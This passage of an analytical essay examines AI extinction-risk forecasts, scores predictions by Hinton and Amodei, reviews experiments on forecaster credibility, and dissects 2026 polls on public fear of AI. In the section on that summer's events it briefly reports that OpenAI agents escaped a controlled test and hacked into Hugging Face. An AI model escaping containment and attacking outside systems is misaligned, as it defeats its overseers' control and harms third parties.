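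|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5% | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | Nine "expert forecasters", in 2023 |
| 2.1% | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 89 superforecasters |
| 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | The same 89 superforecasters |

The two lower figures are from the persuasion tournament. The column credits them to superforecasters "and other experts", but they are the medians for superforecasters alone. For the 30.5 percent figure, the column gives only the year and the size of the group.

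Véliz said of these numbers that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", which suggests that we can learn little about the world from them. She told the newspaper that predictions are guesses, and that what people want influences what they expect. She suspects that some of those who give high odds do so partly as marketing. She also thinks that attention to such forecasts is itself dangerous, because frightened people may freeze, or hand power to anyone who promises them safety.

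These estimates differ less than they appear to. The 2.1 percent for catastrophe and the 0.38 percent for extinction don't conflict, since the same people gave both. They thought, roughly, that fewer than one in five AI catastrophes on that scale would kill everyone. The 30.5 percent estimate covers an extra century. If the annual risk were constant, it would come to about 15 percent by 2100.

That is still seven times the superforecasters' figure, even though it is for a worse event. So Véliz is right that well-informed people disagree enormously. Grace concedes in her FAQ that AI experts' predictions vary so widely that individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's combined judgement might be better.

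The implications of ignorance are less clear, because someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe has a reason to keep off it. Hinton regards all such figures as guesses, but he still told the BBC in September that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Véliz doesn't treat the estimates as worthless either. She writes that the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", which implies that the numbers carry some information.

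Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds. People used to assume that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys showed this to be false. Governments also have to guess, since deciding whether to regulate a technology depends on somebody's view of the danger. She would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. But she thinks people should treat the figures as rough estimates and a reason for more careful analysis, and shouldn't act on the exact numbers.

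Disagreement can also be informative if researchers find out what people disagree about. On the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that the danger would be much lower if AI improved more slowly and society had time to adapt. When the institute told them to assume rapid progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled. A politician who can't tell whether 2.4 or 5 percent is nearer the truth can still learn from this that the speed of progress matters. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 researchers about the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported that three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, that others thought it low, and that a third group thought too little was known to give a figure. The headline described researchers as split but didn't include the figures.

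If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will hardly help anyone choose between the superforecasters' 0.1 percent and the experts' 0.3 percent. The institute therefore also asks about nearer, more likely events, such as how well AI will do on a particular test.

The tournament's participants did badly on some of these. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups had expected much slower progress. One such question can't show who is right about extinction, and predicting a mathematics result is a different skill from predicting how societies and machines will behave in a crisis. But the error is relevant to the panel's low figures, because those depend on how fast its members expect AI to improve.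 If the superforecasters are underestimating the pace again, their own answers under rapid progress would put the risk by 2100 nearer to 5 percent than to 2.4 percent.

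## Dated predictions that can now be checked

The superforecasters' error on the Mathematical Olympiad was easy to establish because the Forecasting Research Institute had specified the event and the deadline in advance. People who make predictions in talks or interviews rarely do that, so critics and defenders argue about what the prediction was. Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists is probably the best-known example in AI.

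### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told an audience that people should "stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes his reason, that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". (Deep learning is the technique behind most of today's AI.) Hinton called his prediction "completely obvious", but added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that none of the other AI researchers on stage objected, and that he too found the argument compelling.

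Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than people, a question within his own field. Whether to train fewer radiologists also depends on what else radiologists do and how hospitals, regulators and insurers behave, and Hinton had no special knowledge of that.

The advice was bad. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400 by 2025, even though its radiology department was using over 250 AI models. Gans reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Average pay had risen by 48 percent in ten years, to $520,000. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26 percent over the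 next 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, gives several reasons why radiologists kept their jobs. Diagnosis takes only about a third of their time. Most radiology AI models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Regulators require new approval whenever a developer retrains a model, and insurers worry that a faulty one would harm many patients at once.

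Staff numbers can't show whether the prediction was right, since a hospital could hire more radiologists even if its software read scans better than they did. Critics often judged it by those numbers anyway. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of predictions, marks it as incorrect because the number of American radiologists has grown. The archive gives the deadline as 2021 and leaves out the words "It might be 10 years". AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* called the prediction "completely off the mark", but described it as a claim that AI would do everything radiologists can do, which is much more than Hinton had said.

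A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, used the full ten years for his prediction, which would put the deadline in November 2026, a few weeks from now. The single-purpose models that Gans described in 2025 were far from fulfilling it.

Hinton qualified the remark in May 2025. He told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Being right about the direction is a weak defence, because a forecast without a deadline can never be proved wrong. He gave a more useful answer in a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, admitting that he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years, counted from 2016, gives a deadline of 2031, which people can check.

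The mistake doesn't seem to have hurt Hinton's credibility much outside radiology. When he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of extinction was not unreasonable, the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes the exchange as an example of how readily journalists defer to AI researchers. One interview is weak evidence, but the presenter could have asked how sure Hinton was of this forecast, given his mistaken prediction about radiologists.

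### Amodei and 90 percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Dario Amodei was asked about jobs and said that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90 percent of the code, adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive until it could do those things too.

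Fortune (2025) dropped Amodei's "I think" that week and wrote that AI "will be writing" 90 percent of all code in three to six months. It quoted his "may" about the following year correctly, but a photo caption stated outright that AI would be writing all code by then. The article also said the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs", although Amodei expected programmers to become more productive at first.

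By the end of the six months, critics were calling the prediction a failure, and most assumed Amodei had meant all the code in the world. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that the prediction was nowhere near coming true across the industry. A column in The Information used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and the grade was an F. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but a founder interviewed for the column also thought AI was writing far less than 90 percent of the code that runs behind the scenes of an app.

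Amodei defended the prediction that autumn, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI now wrote 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, accepted the narrower reading that the prediction was only about Anthropic, and still judged it false. The post estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was closer to 90 percent if single-use scripts were included, but most people wouldn't count those as part of "the code".

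Later figures depend just as much on what is being counted.

| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code that reaches production | September 2025 | 20–25% | Claude, for The Information |
| Anthropic's merged code | October 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, US | January 2026 | about 29% | a study in *Science* |
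| Anthropic's code, company-wide | January 2026 | 70–90% | an Anthropic spokesperson |
| Anthropic's merged code | May 2026 | over 80% | Anthropic |

The January figures come from *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). There, the head of Anthropic's coding tool put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", higher than the spokesperson's figure.

The May figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which explains in a footnote that the company's leaders had claimed 90 percent or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. The footnote describes "over 80%" as conservative, because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than typed by a person. Even so, fourteen months after Amodei spoke, the company's most careful published measure did not confirm 90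 percent.

The prediction therefore missed its deadline under either reading. But Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who relied on Amodei would have had a better idea of where Anthropic was heading than someone who expected little change. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be writing 90 percent of new code everywhere. Its writer had put the prediction in his calendar a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it.

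He thought the real flaw was that readers can learn so little from the percentage. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI's share is 90 percent even though nobody has been replaced. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the other 20 percent would still be 1.6 times the engineer's output in 2024. The true multiple is probably lower, since Claude's share was above 80 percent and people didn't type all of the rest. But the figures don't show that engineers had stopped writing code.

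A Redwood Research post also estimated the size of Amodei's error. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65 percent chance of success within six. The post's author had expected it to take longer, and estimated that he had beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. That is a modest error, which a forecaster should expect to make now and then.

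The author, a well-informed critic, was more troubled by "absolutely true" than by the missed prediction itself. He worried that Anthropic would be equally slow to admit a mistake if its forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 proved wrong. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, though he still trusted the company's precise written ones. He also praised Amodei for making a checkable prediction and didn't want his criticism to discourage others from doing the same.

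### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's warning about jobs can't be scored yet. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported his view that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next one to five years. This often-repeated sentence is the reporters' paraphrase of his remarks. The next day he told CNN that he had no exact timeline (Maruf, *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*).

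Amodei's warning covers the period to May 2030, and Boys Who Cried AI lists it as open. If the losses haven't happened by then, the warning still won't have clearly failed, because he said only that they "could" happen. He also said he was speaking out so that governments and companies would prepare, and if they prevented the losses, he would have been right to warn them.

Within a year, journalists began to check Amodei's warning of a white-collar bloodbath. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. He was appealing to the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes legal work cheap, for example, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei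 spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that Amodei weakened this argument almost at once by adding that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". The speed matters because markets need time to create the new demand.

Three weeks later Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were "admitting they were wrong". Altman had called himself "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. But Amodei had only shifted his emphasis in his remarks about Jevons, with a large caveat, and in June he again said that lasting job losses might be an "intrinsic property" of the technology.

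The best evidence so far against Amodei's warning comes from his own company. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. It had not risen faster among people whose work Claude is often used to automate than among others, and McCrory didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. However, he found that companies were hiring fewer young people in the most exposed jobs, the group Amodei's warning was about.

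Lichtenberg concluded that the data undermine the size and timing of the original warning, without proving it wrong. That is fair, but a quiet start should change a forecast less than one might think. Suppose someone gave a 40 percent chance that unemployment would reach 10 percent, spread evenly over the second to fifth years. If it hasn't done so by the end of the second year, that year's 10 points are ruled out. That leaves 30 points out of a possible 90, so the chance is now 33 percent, and it would take several more quiet years to discredit the forecast.

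### What a mistake costs in experiments

These cases can't show how much credibility a forecaster loses by being wrong, because Hinton's prize and Amodei's job also affect how people see both men. Experimenters can hold such factors constant.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, studied experts who say something is unlikely shortly before it happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or both, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, both before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

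The volcanologist lost credibility with every version of the forecast, even though an event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. The loss was largest when the forecast used only the word "unlikely" and smallest when it gave only the number. Putting "unlikely" before the number reduced credibility significantly more than giving the number alone. Format explained about 8 percent of the variation in the loss of credibility and 22 percent of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been.

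In a second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or forest fire that an expert had described as "unlikely" or given a chance of "20%" or "10–30%". The expert again lost the most credibility with "unlikely", and the point estimate and the range did equally well. A third experiment, with 246 people, found no significant difference between forecasts of 20%, 10–30% and 15–25%. Some losses were large even with numbers. Among people who were less comfortable with numbers, the expert in the fire story lost about one point on a five-point scale.

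Jenkins and colleagues think "unlikely" fares worse than numbers because it draws attention to the event not happening, so people are more surprised when it does. Before the outcome was known, the format made no consistent difference to credibility, so a test that measured credibility only then would have missed the advantage of numbers.

This result matters mainly for people who reassure the public about AI. If an AI disaster happens, a sceptic who called it "unlikely" will probably look worse than one who said 5 percent. Giving a number may do less to protect people who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen. An earlier study by the same team found no difference between verbal and numerical forecasts when an event that an expert had called "likely" did not occur.

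People can lose more credibility for an error if they were confident about it. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues tested this in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), two experiments in which people judged witnesses who turned out to have made a mistake. The mistake did more harm to witnesses who had been confident about that part of their testimony. Afterwards, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. In a 2008 follow-up, people chose between two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and favoured the one whose confidence had matched her accuracy.

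This limits the confidence heuristic, because people who can check a speaker's claims also ask whether the speaker's confidence was justified. By that standard, "completely obvious" was the part of Hinton's remark that most damaged his credibility, while "may" should have protected Amodei's credibility on the second half of his. But most people hear forecasts secondhand, unlike jurors, who hear witnesses directly, and anyone who read only Fortune's photo caption never saw the "may".

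Forecasters can also lose trust by revising a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle showed people two reports by an invented climate scientist, from 2001 and 2014. In one experiment, people trusted the scientist more when the predicted range of warming had narrowed than when it had widened. Participants judged the same final range to be better when the earlier one had been wider. They also expected the next report to continue the trend. The study is a conference poster and gives no sample sizes.

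In the other experiment, only one end of the range moved. People again saw a narrower range as an improvement, but did not trust the scientist more for it. Raising the upper end seemed to do less harm than lowering the lower end, perhaps because a higher maximum suggests more danger rather than more doubt, but the difference in trust was not quite statistically significant. Only one of the two experiments therefore supports the poster's conclusion that people trust narrowing ranges more.

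A forecaster who learns that a question is harder than she thought should widen her range, but these results suggest she may lose credibility if she does. They don't show how people react when a whole forecast moves later and then earlier, as the *AI 2027* team's dates did. Such a reversal might look like indecision if people expect trends to continue, but the poster reports no test of one.

### Have most insiders' predictions failed?

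Some critics think past AI predictions have already been wrong often enough to dismiss the warnings. The subheading of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) says of people who work in AI that "most of their predictions have been wrong", and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

"Most" is a claim about a proportion, so checking it requires a list of predictions that weren't chosen for being wrong. A set of famous failures isn't such a list, and neither is an archive called Boys Who Cried AI, whose name implies that it collects false alarms. Ball's example of hype, a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, is still unresolved. Of the three predictions above, Hinton's had not come true after five years, Amodei's about code missed its deadline, and the one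 about jobs still has years before its deadline.

Insiders have also underestimated AI, as AI experts did when they forecast its chances at the Mathematical Olympiad. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2020 his group had correctly expected AI to keep improving as companies spent far more on training it. A fair count of insiders' predictions would have to include this one, although it rests on his own recollection and people tend to remember their successes.

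Ball's argument about expertise is stronger. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but objects to journalists' assumption that the people who build AI know best what it will do to the world. Hinton's mistake supports him, because Hinton's advice depended on how hospitals work. The disagreement between Amodei and McCrory also supports him, since McCrory, an economist, has looked at the employment data and sees much less damage. Neither case gives much reason to distrust insiders about how quickly AI itself will improve, but a forecast of extinction also requires knowing how AI will affect the world.

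### Why a 10 percent warning is not a false alarm

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy repeatedly raises false alarms, and the villagers are right to trust him less. Critics of AI warnings argue that researchers are losing the public's trust in the same way.

If the boy who cried wolf had said each evening that there was a 10 percent chance of a wolf that night, nine quiet nights in ten would match his forecast. The villagers could still be right to stand guard. If a night of guarding costs as much as one sheep and a wolf would eat twenty, an unguarded flock would lose two sheep a night on average.

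Quiet nights are some evidence against the boy. Suppose a villager starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the boy's 10 percent estimate is right and a 50 percent chance that there are no wolves. After one quiet night, her confidence in the boy should fall to about 47 percent. After ten, it should fall to about 26 percent, since there was only a 35 percent chance of ten quiet nights if he was right. So the complaint has some force against a forecaster who gives 10 percent warnings about many separate disasters, none of which happens.

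A safe outcome is only weak evidence against a single warning about one decade. If humanity reaches 2036 safely, that will count only slightly against a 10 percent estimate of extinction, because the same estimate gave a 90 percent chance of safety. The number of people who gave the warning makes no difference. If ten researchers each give a 10 percent chance of extinction over the same decade, a safe decade is still only one observation, though a newspaper could easily report it as ten failed predictions.

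In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how people react to false alarms about the weather. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt when no freeze followed. Very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow it.

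This finding is encouraging for people who give numerical forecasts, but these participants saw the result every morning, so they could learn that a 30 percent chance of frost often means no frost. Nobody can learn from repeated experience how to interpret a 10 percent chance of extinction.

Audiences may therefore treat a 10 percent warning as a false alarm. People in Jenkins's experiments rated an expert lower when an event he had given a 20 percent chance happened, which suggests that many had taken the forecast to mean it wouldn't. Someone who hears a 10 percent warning along with a demand for drastic action may just as easily assume the event is being predicted. Many people will also remember the wrong deadline. Hubinger's ten years end in September 2036, but readers who saw headlines giving the date as 2030 will think his estimate has expired long before then. If his figure is close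 to 10 percent, he could guard against this by saying now that he expects humanity will probably still be here in 2036, but that he thinks the danger is much too high.

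## What the public believed after hearing the warnings

After Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings about AI in September 2026, pollsters asked Americans separately whether they had noticed the warnings, whether they believed them, and whether they trusted the people who gave them.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some may have exaggerated, but the news clearly reached far beyond people who work on AI. It is much harder to tell whether a warning changed anyone's beliefs. Researchers can test this by showing a warning to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, as two teams did in 2024.

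### Does a closer date cause more worry?

Critics of the title *AI 2027* assumed that a close date frightens people. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a related experiment on 2,440 American adults, about jobs rather than extinction. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that it would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group got no date.

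Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that the three texts, taken together, raised concern about unemployment. But texts with closer dates generally did not raise it more than those with distant ones, and the texts had no effect on which policies people supported. Participants' own estimates of when AI would take over jobs also hardly changed.

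The only date that significantly raised worry by itself was 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the university's news story about the study, suggests that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away. That would be discouraging for forecasters who expect AGI soon, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the experts' forecasts. The 2026 text may also have worried people almost as much as the 2060 text without the effect reaching significance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two such groups would miss a real effect of a tenth of a standard deviation more often than not.

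The university's news story contradicts itself about the main result. Near the top, it says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. Further down, it says that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant ones, which fits the abstract. The headline says that people "don't worry", but the experiment tested only whether a text added to their worry, so it can't show that they had none to begin with.

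Each text also gave a single year, so the experiment can't show how people react to a range or a probability. The participants answered more than two years before Coxon resigned, and the earliest of the three dates has since arrived.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics accept that people believe extinction warnings but argue that the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim between February and June 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

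The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none.

In the February and June experiments, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The change was modest given that they had just read five alarming headlines, and it may not have lasted.

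The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but probably won't has no clear way to answer. After the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi worried that the question combined different judgements, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

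The effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent. In February, people who had read about catastrophe also thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower out of 10, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In June, in the largest experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and could easily have been due to chance. These results show no consistent sign of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the "do not distract" in the paper's title.

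Participants in the June experiment thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because human extinction should score far higher than a biased hiring program. The 1-to-10 scale may not have gone high enough to show the difference, or people may not have been imagining extinction literally.

These experiments also measured only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction warnings could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention from present harms, even if ordinary readers remain just as concerned about those harms.

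### How three answers became 63 percent

Politico commissioned the most widely quoted poll of September 2026. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

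Politico added these up and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The total combines people who expect AI to destroy humanity with people who may think it quite unlikely, since one person might call a 3 percent risk moderate and another might call a 30 percent risk moderate. Without the moderate group, the figure is 37 percent. Only the 17 percent clearly said that AI would probably destroy humanity, and "one day" sets no deadline.

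Headline writers then reported a judgement about risk as an emotion. Common Dreams wrote that the 63 percent "fear" AI could end humanity, and Landymore (2026) went further with the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But someone can see a moderate risk of a distant catastrophe without being terrified, as most people do with nuclear war.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* kept the phrase "moderate risk" and interpreted the result mainly as a sign of how much people dislike AI. That is a sensible reading of at least some answers, since people who are angry about their electricity bills or afraid for their jobs may choose the gloomiest option without thinking much about extinction.

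CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that other people would misuse it. The title of a CBS video about the poll, Salvanto's *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, uses "think" instead of "worry" and omits the distinction between the two dangers.

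Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. Coxon and Hubinger were warning about AI that nobody can control, so the 73 percent figure may overstate how many people believed them.

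### Polls that look like a trend

An earlier poll could help show whether the warnings raised fear of extinction. *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (The Star, 2023) reported a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Android Central reported a 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the summer's AI hacking incidents became public.

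| Poll | Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
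| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The questions in this table differ too much to establish that fear rose from 53 to 63 percent in a year, or that it halved by the spring of 2026 and then more than doubled. The 53 percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, which is a stronger belief than seeing a moderate risk of it. The Argument's poll also used the word "likely", and about half as many people agreed, but it surveyed registered voters instead of all adults and asked about extinction instead of destruction.

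Polls of general opinion on AI vary just as much. In March 2026, 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll cited in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). In July, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported that 56 percent of voters had a favourable view in a HarrisX poll. The pollsters used different methods and probably asked different questions, and opinion probably didn't change that much in four months.

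For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. About 34 percent thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28 percent thought it would lead to machines that can do every job as well as people. Someone could hold the first belief without the second, for instance if they thought a superintelligence might be unable to do physical work. More likely, some people agreed with the first idea because it was more vivid, much as AI researchers gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general.

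### The same question asked twice

A few pollsters repeated a question, and their results show much less movement in 2026 than the table might suggest. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. But the whole rise from August could be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so if the August poll was about as large, the margin of error for the difference between them was about 4 points.

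Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its previous poll on AI. That poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 March, had already reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good. On this question, opinion became more negative before the summer's hacking and Coxon's resignation, then stayed about the same. This doesn't rule out an effect of the warnings, because people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm from AI in daily life.

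In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

Both groups heard the same warnings for three years, from Hinton, Yudkowsky and many others, so the warnings alone can't explain why only one group became more worried. People may have chosen whom to listen to based on their politics. President Trump has dismissed fears about extinction and supports rapid AI development, which gives his supporters a reason to relax and his opponents a reason to worry more.

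The split was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent of each group thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The largest gap was in the "significant" category, chosen by 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters.

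### Other things that happened that summer

Even a clear rise in September would not show that Coxon and Hubinger had changed people's minds, because the public already had other reasons to be alarmed about AI. OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face. Someone who had never heard of Coxon could read about this and conclude that AI is hard to control. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll, also mentioned the attack as a cause for alarm.

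Statements by the heads of the AI companies made it even harder to isolate the effect of the two researchers' posts. Amodei called for slower AI development just before Public First began its poll, and Altman and Elon Musk also supported a slowdown. A respondent who saw a significant risk on 14 September might have got the idea from any of them.

Some of the hostility to AI is also older than these events and has little to do with extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that three polling organisations found that public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried that electricity prices would rise.

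A better test would be to interview the same people before and after 8 September, ask them the same question about extinction, and find out which warnings they had seen. Even this wouldn't fully separate the effects of the warnings and the hacking, since people who follow AI news would have heard about both. Coxon also used the Hugging Face attack as proof that his fear was reasonable, so someone who found him convincing may have been convinced partly by the attack.

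Two separate polls could also miss a real change. The difference between two polls the size of Politico's would have a margin of error of about 3 points. If the warnings had persuaded 2% of American adults, or more than five million people, the polls probably wouldn't have detected it.

### Believing without acting

Many people believed in the danger before September but didn't treat it as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Someone who can't pay her rent may well care about extinction and still put the cost of living first, though Jain's headline says that these people "don't care". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported in April that the public ranked existential risk lowest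 among its concerns about AI, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety.

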